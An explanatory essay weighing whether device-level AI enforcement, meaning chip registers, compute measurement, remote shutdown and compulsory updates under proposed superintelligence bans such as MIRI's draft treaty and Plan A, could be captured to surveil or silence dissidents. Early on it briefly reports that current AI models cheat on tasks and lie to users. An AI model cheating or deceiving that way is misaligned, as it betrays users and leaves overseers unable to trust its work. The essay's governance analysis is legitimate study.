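# Could device-level AI enforcement be turned against dissent?

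## What device-level AI enforcement is, and what capturing it would mean

Device-level AI enforcement means rules on artificial intelligence that the computing device itself carries out. A function in the chip, or software on the machine, reports, limits or blocks certain kinds of work, and an outside authority decides which kinds. Researchers have sketched versions of this for the specialised processors in data centres. Personal computers and phones are discussed much less often. They are included because some people want to ban the most powerful AI for decades, and a ban that long might eventually have to cover ordinary machines. A government could also use a system with that reach to watch its opponents or switch off their computers.

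### Why some people want a ban

The ban targets superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The fullest proposal is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts from how companies make AI systems. They train a model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. No one can reliably read a model's goals from its weights or write goals into them. Current models already cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could disempower humanity for good.

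MIRI's team holds that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome once AI outperforms people at everything. Nobody knows how hard the underlying problem is or whether five years would be enough to solve it, so the draft has no end date and allows the halt to last decades.

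A version of the idea reached Congress in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, uses a wider definition than MIRI's, one that includes AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. People who try to evade the ban would face up to 20 years in prison. Senator Sanders argued that companies whose leaders admit they are losing control should not build something more advanced (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The same week, President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The bill has not become law.

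### Why chips are the point of control

AI development depends on data, algorithms and compute, the processing power that trains or runs a model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can copy data and algorithms across the world, whereas a chip is a physical object that its owner can keep from others. AI chips, the specialised processors used in data centres rather than in phones, laptops and gaming computers, are also rare. As of 2023, they made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced.

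Few companies can make AI chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates most of the advanced ones, using a lithography machine that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. The data centres that house the chips are hard to hide. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips draws as much power as a small city and is visible to satellites, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As long as a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips to train, a government can look for data centres instead of searching people's belongings.

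### The MIRI treaty's limits

The treaty counts compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and sets these limits:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
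- Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.
- Models that predate the treaty may receive up to 10^23 FLOP of further training.
- Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents must sit in a declared, monitored facility.

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of 2025 that performs about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them cost around $500,000 that year, so very few individuals own that many. A limit of 16 also fits the other limits. Running at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a violator outside the monitored sites could manage a medium-sized run, but a prohibited one would be very slow. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. MIRI's team thinks authorities could easily find a site with 100,000 chips, is unsure about sites with 1,000, and expects real difficulty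 with sites below 100. The team calls all these figures guesses and says the cluster limit may have to drop to 8.

### How the limit slides towards personal machines

The same team assumes, from the historical trend, that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold a year while research continues. To give the same assurance, the cluster limit has to fall at the same rate, from 16 H100-equivalents to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. At 2025 prices, the three-year limit is roughly $18,500 of hardware, which a keen hobbyist could afford. After five years it is about $2,000, the price of a good gaming computer. Scher and colleagues conclude that on this trend ordinary consumer computers eventually become dangerous, and watching data centres is no longer enough.

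I would use this calculation to see how fast the limit falls, not to predict a date, because nobody knows how much margin the starting figure of 16 contains. The rate is uncertain too. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a later MIRI paper, reports estimates of the yearly fall that range from threefold to sixtyfold. At sixtyfold, the limit would drop from 16 to about 0.27 in a single year. The treaty would ban the research that drives this fall, and much depends on whether that ban holds. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how many known advances researchers could still have found under various compute caps, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. MIRI hopes that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skill to do this research, few enough to keep track of. AI systems that do the research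 themselves would remove that advantage.

The problem could reach small machines even without better algorithms. Developers may learn to train one large model across many small clusters, each within the limit. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 processors, while running it takes a single cluster of a few. If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model and its weights leaked, the authorities would have to control every machine able to run it, which Barnett thinks could be effectively impossible.

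No current proposal asks governments to monitor personal computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that doing so is feasible and call it "certainly not morally desirable". Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) come closest in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, which lists limits on sales of personal computers and gaming processors, and compulsory monitoring of "certain hardware", among possible measures. They rate the technology as immature and hope to exempt consumer machines unless dangerous models have already spread or the compute needed has become very low. The threefold sum describes that exception.

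The bills now before Congress stop well short of device-level enforcement. The Sanders–Casar summary has no rule for personal devices. The Chip Security Act, which negotiators are considering for the annual defence bill, covers exported AI chips and responds to smuggling. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The act would have the Commerce Department choose among methods such as inspections, company declarations and location signals from the chip. The chip industry's trade association has called the act's tracking rules potentially infeasible, but Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

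The AI Kill Switch Act would place the control with AI developers, not in users' devices. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to slow or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it.

### What a device system would have to do

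If a government extended AI enforcement to personal devices, its system would need to identify each device, measure its work, report the result, stop the work on remote command, and accept updates. Plans for data-centre chips include a counterpart to each of these functions. A function in a chip that reports on the chip's use or enforces a rule about it is called a hardware-enabled mechanism.

Enforcement starts with identification, because an authority cannot apply a rule to a machine it cannot tell apart from others. The MIRI draft requires each government to file a register of its large clusters, listing the location and type of the chips and their serial numbers or other unique identifiers, and to update it at least every 90 days. On a personal device, the identifier would identify a person once somebody matched it to a purchase, a phone contract or an account.

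AI work is harder to measure on a home computer than in a data centre. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, network traffic and power draw, which together give a fair picture of a data centre's activity, though power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). These signals would reveal even less about a home computer, which runs many kinds of programs in small amounts. The obvious remedy is to inspect the programs and files themselves, but a system that did so could also read what people keep on their computers.

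The device must then send its findings to somebody. Barnett wants new AI chips to carry location trackers that owners cannot turn off, so that a chip works only after proving where it is. A tracker like that on a phone would record the owner's movements.

A remote stop can take two forms. MIRI's draft mentions remote deactivation, which would let the treaty's governing council disable chips when it cannot verify compliance. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip licence, a signed permission that the chip needs to do certain work. If licences expire, the authority can stop the machine by not issuing the next licence, without sending any command.

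Finally, the device has to accept updates, because the thresholds will change and attackers will find security flaws. Scher and colleagues note that owners could refuse to update their chips' firmware, the low-level software inside them, so a serious system would make updates compulsory. This function deserves the most attention because an update can change what the other four do. Unless the hardware prevents it, whoever signs the updates could replace a program that counts arithmetic operations with one that searches for particular documents, and the owner might never find out. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even for data-centre chips, careless design could give governments a new means of surveillance and of suppressing legitimate activity.

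### Capture and repurposing

Repurposing means using a system for a purpose other than the one that justified building it. Capture means that people who use the system for their own political advantage gain control of it, or that those who control it come to serve them. The two often go together, but either can happen alone. Police who used the device register to trace stolen laptops would be repurposing it without capturing it. A government that enforced the AI rules to the letter, but only against newspapers and opposition parties, would have captured the system without changing its purpose. Such selective enforcement is harder to prove, because each order would look proper.

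Incumbents are best placed to capture device-level AI enforcement: governments in office, their security agencies and dominant firms. No country yet enforces AI rules on personal devices, so evidence about how incumbents would behave has to come from other device-control infrastructure, meaning any system that lets an outside party read, restrict or switch off many people's devices. Examples include compulsory phone software and government orders to cut off internet access.

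Capture can happen without a change of leadership, when the people who built the system for one purpose start using it for another. MIRI's draft gives its governing council two founding members, the United States and China, and requires them to agree on any new step. (An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, had 15 council members and an assembly of all the parties.) Requiring agreement makes the international body hard to redirect, but it does much less to restrain a ministry that already holds the registers and stop codes for its own territory. MIRI concedes that authoritarians could misuse parts of the scheme, though it thinks the current race to superintelligence carries a greater danger of that kind.

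Control of the system could also pass to someone new through an election, a coup or the theft of the signing keys. A twenty-year ban would span five American presidential terms. The government that promises restraint when it builds the system will almost certainly not be the one running it at the end, and its successor would inherit a working system without having to persuade anyone to build it.

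The scope of enforcement can also widen in small steps, each with a reason. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body may change the compute thresholds and the cluster limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts thirty days unless the council approves it. MIRI's team already foresees cutting the cluster limit from 16 to 8, and admits that its definition of AI may be too broad and needs work to clearly exclude things like spellcheckers. If the compute needed for a given capability does fall threefold a year, officials would have legitimate grounds to tighten the rules every year, and could cite the same grounds in bad faith.

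## The case that enforcement would be turned against dissent

Each time the authorities tightened the limits, enforcement would move closer to ordinary people's machines. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, based his 2023 case against a long pause on that prospect. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. A pause could last that long without anyone planning it. The German government meant its 2011 moratorium on nuclear power to last three months, but it became part of a full phase-out. A pause on AI could be harder to lift, because the obvious condition for lifting it is proof that new systems are safe, and nobody knows how to prove that a model isn't hiding its intentions.

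### Why a long pause might need surveillance

Matthew Barnett's argument rests on the falling price of computation. Based on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, he expected that developers could eventually train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The MIRI treaty limits training runs to the same amount of computation, so by his estimate a run within the limit could one day produce human-level AI. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If a worldwide ban made hardware about ten times more expensive, ordinary progress could bring the price back down within a decade.

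Algorithms improve faster still. He cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given result in computer vision halved about every nine months. Much of that progress comes from small experiments and papers posted online, so halting it would mean policing what people normally regard as free speech. Any country that kept going while others stopped could also become enormously rich. He compared this with tax havens, which governments have failed to close despite a shared interest in doing so.

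He concluded that "plausibly the only way" to sustain a pause for more than a few decades was a global police state. He called this conclusion uncertain and did not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting a police state. He agreed that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he thought the evidence for that fell short. To illustrate what such a state might look like, he used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothetical "freedom tag", a compulsory device worn around the neck with cameras and microphones that feed a monitoring station.

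He expected the distrust and corruption that built up under the pause to outlast it. As evidence he cited Germany, where East and West had similar political cultures before the country's division, yet easterners were still more likely to vote for socialist politicians long after reunification. This shows that political habits persist, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of surveillance, since East Germans also lived through forty years of one-party rule, state schooling and a planned economy.

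Even a government that enforced the ban in good faith would have to watch a great many people, so this argument doesn't depend on capture. It does depend on costs continuing to fall. The tax haven comparison is also loose, because a haven needs only a favourable law, while a large AI project needs chips that very few companies can make. If a treaty controlled those chips and slowed research, monitoring could stay inside data centres for longer than he assumed. His argument is strongest for a ban lasting several decades.

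### Ball's objection to monitored chips

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, saw danger in the hardware itself. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) examined "on-chip governance", in which a small extra processor inside an AI chip tracks the chip's location, security status and other characteristics. The careers charity 80,000 Hours describes Ball as the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan.

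Ball granted that a chip examining its own computations could catch people misusing open-weight models, which anybody can download and run and which their developers have no way to monitor. But such a chip has to give somebody access to those computations. He called it, at the very least, a "government-mandated security vulnerability", and at worst a backdoor that gave the government the option to watch all AI computing on those chips.

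A backdoor would be a risk even under a government with good intentions, because foreign governments could exploit it. Ball cited the Chinese infiltration of American telephone networks, which he attributed at least partly to the wiretap access that US law requires phone companies to provide. A similar breach of personal devices would let a foreign security service pursue exiles through a system their host country had built to enforce AI rules. Ball claimed only that a government would have the option of surveillance, and he did not estimate how often governments use such options.

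He also described how controls widen. The Biden administration began restricting chip exports in 2022 under a policy it called "small yard, high fence", which limited Chinese access to a narrow range of products. Smuggling and semi-legal purchases followed. Within about two years, Ball wrote, the administration was trying to regulate the spread of advanced chips and models worldwide. Each step responded to real evasion, so the episode is evidence that controls widen, not that they are abused politically. Ball expected people to evade monitored chips too, by moving AI work to an underground market. People can already run sophisticated models on home hardware, so the authorities' obvious next step would be to look there.

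### The dispute over Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) gave critics of AI controls a detailed proposal to argue about. Written as a story, it recommends that the United States and China slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The plan, called Plan A, would have large data centres inspected in a way both countries can trust. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo explained in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that companies would publish what happens in their research data centres, while data centres serving customers would stay private. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's new computing capacity, in some versions with a kill switch. Plan A would not monitor ordinary people's laptops, so the dispute was about whether the promised privacy would last.

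According to the blogger 1a3orn's *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), the AI 2040 plan would move nearly all AI use into data centres where governments could read the traffic as plain text through optical taps. If the whole economy comes to run on AI, as the plan forecasts, a government with those taps could read a company's search for business advice, an engineer's designs and a candidate's campaign strategy. In 1a3orn's words, "everything that matters on Earth flows through inference", the running of a trained model to answer requests.

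Plan A does include zero data retention, a rule that an AI provider stores none of a user's requests or answers. 1a3orn objected that it would cover very little, because the plan sets three worldwide caps on compute for running models:

- 100,000 H100-equivalents for consumer use with zero data retention
- 100 million with a "probabilistic" form of the rule
- 100 billion with no such rule

At those ceilings, the full guarantee would cover about a millionth of the compute and the probabilistic form about a thousandth. The protected share could start out larger, because the world would take years to reach the highest ceiling. But in the scenario, the United States alone has a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, and 100,000 is one part in 50,000 of that. The protected models would also be comparatively weak.

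People couldn't escape to a private machine either, because the plan bans new advanced open-weight models. One commenter pointed out that hardly anybody runs such models at home. 1a3orn replied, as defenders of encryption do, that if a reasonable number of people have a private option, choosing it doesn't mark anyone as a suspect, and someone who later becomes a target can switch to it.

1a3orn's most damaging point was that the privacy rules are "detachable". The plan has elaborate arrangements to stop either country from leaving the compute deal, but nothing similar to make either keep its promise on data. The reason seems to be that China would have every reason to retaliate if the United States trained a forbidden model, but little reason to cripple American data centres over the US government reading Americans' conversations.

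Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, wrote that Plan A gives the state the structures needed for "deep repression and control", and that its checks would detect countries breaking the deal rather than officials abusing it. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, accepted that its authors had anti-authoritarian aims, but called the result "a recipe for authoritarianism" that broke at least the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for speech and against unreasonable searches. Naam also opposes the plan because he thinks the danger of runaway AI is invented. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Naam at length and answers that restrictions on computing are a long way from what the worst governments in history did.

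### The authors' reply

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) replies that governments already have this power. It argues that the US government can see into data centres whenever it wants, and that the president can already commandeer a company under emergency production law or use export controls to block a model's release. The taps would let the public and foreign governments see into data centres too.

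Commenters found a gap in this answer. One noted that using those powers uses up a great deal of a president's political capital and that the government may lose in court. Another, replying under 1a3orn's essay, pointed out that American officials can compel a company to hand over recorded conversations when they have good reason to suspect wrongdoing, but would have to deceive the company to read other conversations. Direct access through hardware would bypass the company, so nobody there would have the chance to refuse, go to court or tell a journalist. This would be a large change for a dissident, even if the government could in principle have obtained the same messages before.

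One of the plan's authors also replied to 1a3orn directly. The author thought surveillance would be worse under the team's other scenarios, which were sabotaging China's AI projects to gain time, using America's lead for a short burst of safety work, and simply racing. In all of these, fewer companies and countries would have leading models, and the public would know less about how they were trained. Only a complete shutdown, which the team calls Plan S, could seriously be called less frightening with respect to surveillance. The author accepted that the two governments might begin with Plan A and then drop the privacy rules, but said this counted against the other plans too. As a compromise, the author suggested allowing a far larger share of zero data retention and dropping the open-weight ban, and said Plan A would still work reasonably well with these changes.

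That is a fair defence of Plan A compared with a race, but it doesn't answer the warning about capture. Publishing how companies train their models would not by itself reveal who was reading users' requests. Another commenter hoped that competition would help, since companies with similar models would need another way to attract customers and might offer privacy. 1a3orn doubted that China, the United States or the European Union valued privacy enough to compete over it.

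### The argument from the twin plan

A commenter whom others addressed as Thane generalized the complaint about Plan A. Thane argued that for any Plan X that deals with the dangers of AI and keeps power spread out, there is a Plan X* that is identical except that it concentrates power in whoever carries it out. The governments and companies asked to adopt X would benefit more from X*, so they would choose X*. For example, Plan A with zero data retention is an X, and Plan A without it is the matching X*. If China would gain from Plan A, Thane asked, why would it not prefer Plan A without the privacy rules?

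Thane saw one way out: a well-informed public could reject every politician who offered X*. He was very pessimistic about that. He also thought a shutdown might escape the problem. A shutdown would leave nobody in control of a world-changing AI, but the system that enforced it could still closely resemble a repressive one. A programme that checks personal computers for illegal training runs is almost the same as one that also checks them for illegal newspapers.

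The author replied that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that a group of governments that included real democracies would be much less dangerous than a single world dictator. 1a3orn doubted that democracies other than the United States would have much say, because China would object to a body in which it could be outvoted.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on the plan, defends its chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), but he concedes part of Thane's point. He says a "less-idealistic government" could pass the parts that concentrate power, such as the open-weight ban, and skip the parts that spread it, such as the requirement to publish research.

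### What each function becomes in hostile hands

Plan A covers only data centres. A system for personal devices would have the five functions described earlier, and each could be used for repression with little or no new equipment.

A register of devices also identifies their owners, so officials can use it to find people, such as everyone with a computer in one district or the buyer of the laptop that produced a leaflet. An unregistered device also becomes suspicious in itself. A reporter who keeps an anonymous second phone for talking to sources would be breaking the AI rules, whatever they used it for.

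Measurement becomes a content scan when the system starts to examine files. It might compare them with a list of fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from banned models. A fingerprint doesn't show what it came from, so if an official added one for a pamphlet or a leaked video, an expert reading the list would probably not notice. A scanner that used AI to judge meaning would be even easier to redirect, because changing its instructions from flagging plans for a weapon to flagging plans for a labor strike would take only a few words.

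Regular reports from a phone would track its owner. A chip in a data centre never moves, so proof of its location adds almost nothing to the register. But a phone goes with its owner to the lawyer's office and the protest, and the reports from two phones can show who met whom. Even if the system didn't require a location, each report would arrive through a network connection that gives a rough one.

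A remote stop command would let the authority that controls it shut off a particular person's device. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, compared this kind of power with Plan A's threat of mutual destruction, which would let a few actors trigger a worldwide shortage of compute. In a comment that Mowshowitz reprints, he called the threat much safer than a power to "selectively disenfranchise people they consider baddies while exempting themselves". A ruler can't limit a worldwide shortage to an opposition party, but could use a stop command for individual devices against its members. If the command works through expiring licences, the authority could silence an editor by not renewing the licence on the editor's laptop. A judge would have no order to examine, and the editor would have to prove that the failure to renew was deliberate.

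Updates could add new functions to an enforcement system. Designers already treat flexibility as a selling point. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a technical design on MIRI's website, describes a "versatile platform" for data centres that could check whether a machine runs only approved models for uses that are not on a forbidden list. Whoever edits that list can change what the system is used for. On a personal device, an update could also add functions that the original designers deliberately left out.

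The functions are more dangerous together. Police could list the phones that reported from near a rally, look up the owners, and let their licences lapse on the morning of the next rally, citing a suspected breach of the AI rules.

### Which steps follow from the technology

To enforce a rule on a particular machine, an authority must be able to recognise it and stop it. Any working system would therefore provide the basis for a register of devices and an off-switch, although linking a device to a named person is a separate decision. It would be nearly as hard to run the system without updates, but who signs them is a choice.

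Inspectors could check what a data centre was doing without reading its customers' messages. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* sets out a design in which the inspector receives only signed fingerprints of the records. The company keeps the readable records, and the inspector can demand a random sample, which goes into a sealed environment that outputs only an answer in an agreed format. But somebody still has to store the messages for a while, which is hard to reconcile with zero data retention. The arrangement also relies on the company having engineers and lawyers to guard its secrets, but a phone's owner has no such staff.

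The rest of the case depends on whether people in power would want to use the system against opponents and could get past the officials, judges and technicians able to obstruct them. Friedman (2026), in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, criticises Plan A for treating the United States as a single actor. Congress writes the laws and controls spending, courts hear property and constitutional claims, agencies have overlapping powers, and private companies own the data centres. An American president who wanted the version without safeguards would need help from many of these bodies.

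Friedman adds that a state's capacity is specific to particular tasks and does not transfer freely between them. A government that is good at collecting taxes, for example, may be bad at monitoring computers. This is less reassuring for device-level enforcement, because a government that has spent ten years monitoring computers for AI violations has exactly the capacity that political surveillance requires.

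### Would those in charge prefer the version without safeguards?

The strength of the twin-plan argument is that it does not require anyone to act in bad faith. Every safeguard restricts the people who run the system, costs money and sometimes gets in the way of the official purpose, so even well-meaning people will often have a reason to remove it.

A privacy rule can give way for sincere reasons of safety, as happened at one AI company in 2026. Some serious risks show up only across several conversations, and a provider that deletes everything cannot look back at them. Anthropic announced that it would keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, a decision that Axios reported it expected to be unpopular with customers used to zero retention. It later moved to soften the rule for businesses by letting them hold the data themselves. OpenAI faced the same problem but kept its zero-retention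 promise. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system intended to detect such risks without retaining customers' requests. A privacy rule can therefore survive when customers will pay for it and engineers find another method, but citizens under a compulsory system couldn't switch to another provider.

The twin-plan argument gives good reason to think that rulers gain something by dropping the safeguards. But Thane's claim that they would "always" choose X* also requires that the gain always exceed what they lose, such as court cases, elections, and partners who leave the deal. These losses vary enormously. They are small for a government that controls its courts and press. They can be large where companies, legislators or allied countries agreed to the system only because of the safeguards and could still withdraw. Politicians who expect to lose office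 have a further reason for restraint, since the next government would inherit the off-switch while they were in opposition.

Those in charge might also prefer police forces, tax records and armies without safeguards. Yet some countries have kept legal limits on all three for generations, while others never had them or lost them. Since the same preference has led to very different outcomes, it can't show how a device system would end up.

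## The case that enforcement can be kept narrow, or is the lesser danger

Defenders of AI controls have two independent answers to the fear of capture. Some say enforcement can be limited to chip factories and data centres and never reach ordinary people. Others accept that a government might abuse the system, but think an unrestrained race to superintelligence would put freedom in greater danger.

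### Plan A's rules for companies

Plan A regulates companies. Scott Alexander lists its rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. AI chip factories, the companies that buy the chips and the data centres that house them would all have to register with the government and admit inspectors. Buyers would also need permission to resell the chips. Software in the chips would eventually let either country stop them from running at any time. Data centres that train AI would also have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove that they were running the code they claimed.

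The two governments would also trace the chips that already exist. Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A* (2026), reports the planners' estimate that they could find 98.5% of them. Most of these are in enormous data centres, and sales records lead to the rest. The plan accepts that the other 1.5% may stay hidden, because the planners calculate that a country secretly building a military AI with that share would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. This tolerance protects ordinary people, since a scheme that had to find every chip would give officials a reason to search homes and offices.

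### The comparison with controlled medicines

Alexander compares these rules with US regulation of addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Manufacturers and pharmacies register with the government, submit to inspections and prove that their premises are secure. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. The medicine rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, but he sees no sign that they have produced a surveillance state. He thinks chips would be easier to regulate than medicines because fewer and larger companies make them.

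Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile for regulatory burden. It might raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year. The Trump administration already imposed related rules in January 2026. Chipmakers must check their customers' identities as banks do, prove that those customers check the identities of their own customers, and send chips to an outside laboratory for performance tests. Alexander does not remember hearing about these rules at the time, and he knows of no critic of Plan A who objected to them.

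The United States also has long experience with inspectors who work permanently inside private businesses and have no view into anyone's home. Scher and colleagues point out in MIRI's draft treaty that the nuclear regulator stations two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and that meat companies may not slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on site.

The medicine comparison suits factories and data centres well, but medicine rules also reach individuals. Pharmacies must enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult, so a system aimed mainly at companies also produces a list of patients. Alexander also mentions cocaine, whose ban led to no-knock raids, street searches and sniffer dogs at airports. Enforcement differs largely because inspectors can visit the few licensed factories that make Xanax, while cocaine comes from hidden producers,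 so police look for it on people and in their houses. AI chips resemble Xanax as long as dangerous AI requires equipment from a handful of factories. If people could build such AI with computers they already owned, enforcement would look more like enforcement against cocaine.

### Why phones and laptops could stay outside

Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5% to 10% of the world's current phones and computers, linked together. Consumer machines have little memory and exchange data slowly, which wastes much of their computing power. Even with AI chips, the largest successful training run spread across separate sites had reached only about 0.1% of the scale of leading models by July 2026, according to Alexander's essay. The Chinese government might conceivably conscript 5% of the world's devices, but it could not do so in secret, so the United States would not need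 to check what individual devices were doing.

Plan A suggests two possible measures if production of consumer hardware seems likely to reach about twice today's level. One is cap-and-trade, in which governments limit total production and manufacturers buy and sell permits. The other is to redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI. Alexander expects a cap to work as a temporary tax on new devices until redesigned chips make it unnecessary, and nobody would need a licence to own a laptop. A reader of Astral Codex Ten added that explosive growth in consumer computing would show up clearly in economic data. Governments could therefore wait for it before acting.

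Neither a cap on manufacturers nor a limit built permanently into a chip at the factory requires a device to report on its owner. The built-in limit also needs no register of owners and no stop command. A government would find these measures much harder to turn against a dissident than a system that identifies, measures and switches off individual machines. The protection would weaken if manufacturers could alter the limit through updates, and a chip redesign would not cover machines already in use.

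Other researchers propose similar limits. O'Gara and colleagues suggest exempting gaming processors and monitoring only hardware that could cause a catastrophe. They argue that a government could address lesser harms by punishing the developer afterwards. Under MIRI's draft, governments would only have to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. MIRI's team considered requiring registration of all such chips but left it out.

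People already get round the distinction between gaming hardware and AI hardware. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who connected large numbers of gaming processors to train AI, against Nvidia's terms of service. They also cite 2023 reports of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for data centres. Officials could probably deal with operations of that size by inspecting warehouses, but every such case gives them a legitimate reason to narrow the exemption.

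O'Gara and colleagues also call it "unclear" how much hardware mechanisms would add to repression, since authoritarian governments already have facial recognition and internet censorship. That is a reasonable judgement about chips in data centres, but it is less reassuring about phones, which their proposal would not cover.

Alexander goes further, claiming that people already live under surveillance much like the kind they fear. He cites the case of a shooter who killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities. The company's leaders decided not to because they saw no credible or imminent threat. The episode shows that AI companies read some private conversations. But OpenAI decided what the police would see, and a compulsory state system could take that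 decision away from companies.

### How long dangerous training stays out of reach

The 5% to 10% estimate is based on today's training methods. MIRI's team assumes that the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year. At that rate, matching today's leading models would take 0.2% to 0.4% of today's devices after three years and 0.02% to 0.04% after five. These figures overstate the danger from phones, which would still be hard to link into one training run, but they show how fast the margin could disappear. Production of consumer hardware is also growing, and at the current rate it would reach Plan A's trigger of twice today's level in the mid-2030s, even without an AI boom.

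The defenders acknowledge this limit. O'Gara and colleagues write that many of the mechanisms they describe would no longer be enough if people could train dangerous models on consumer devices, and they recommend reviewing the rules at least once a year. Alexander thinks the trouble would start earlier, when dangerous training becomes possible on the kind of hardware a university owns, because anyone could then be hiding a few supercomputers and the United States and China could no longer verify their deal. He concedes in Astral Codex Ten that stopping the trend entirely "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions".

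Plan A aims to finish before that happens. It would spend much of the 2030s using AIs about as capable as the most brilliant humans, confined to secure data centres, to work out how to make superintelligence safe by about 2040. Alexander gives another reason to hurry, which is that arms agreements rarely last. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for a few decades until New START expired in 2026.

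The first defence is therefore convincing for a programme that ends on time after ten or fifteen years. If the safety problem were still unsolved in 2040, leaders would have to choose between building superintelligence anyway and extending the controls to smaller machines. MIRI's ban has no end date, so it cannot work by finishing early and has to stop the trend.

### What the ban on research is for

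MIRI's draft would ban some research to limit advances that reduce the computing power AI needs. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps from single discoveries as well as steady yearly progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power required by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might also need far less hardware.

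The ban would therefore cover better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a training run across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Officials could extend it to research that makes consumer hardware good at AI training. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. By restricting a small group of researchers, the draft aims to keep ordinary computers too weak to be dangerous. If the ban held, governments would have no reason to watch those computers.

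Those researchers would lose much of their freedom. They could not publish, teach or fund banned work. Inspectors could interview them, track their jobs and place auditors inside some of their organisations. MIRI's team estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds may be critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or perhaps tens of millions know the basics. If important discoveries started to come from these larger groups, the authorities would have to widen their monitoring.

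The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite should worry anyone concerned about dissent. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody produces it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from revealing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law violates the constitutional protection of free speech. The United States also controlled encryption as a military technology until 1996, which kept private companies from developing and using it more widely. Encryption also protects dissidents, so a rule made for national security held back one of the main defences against surveillance.

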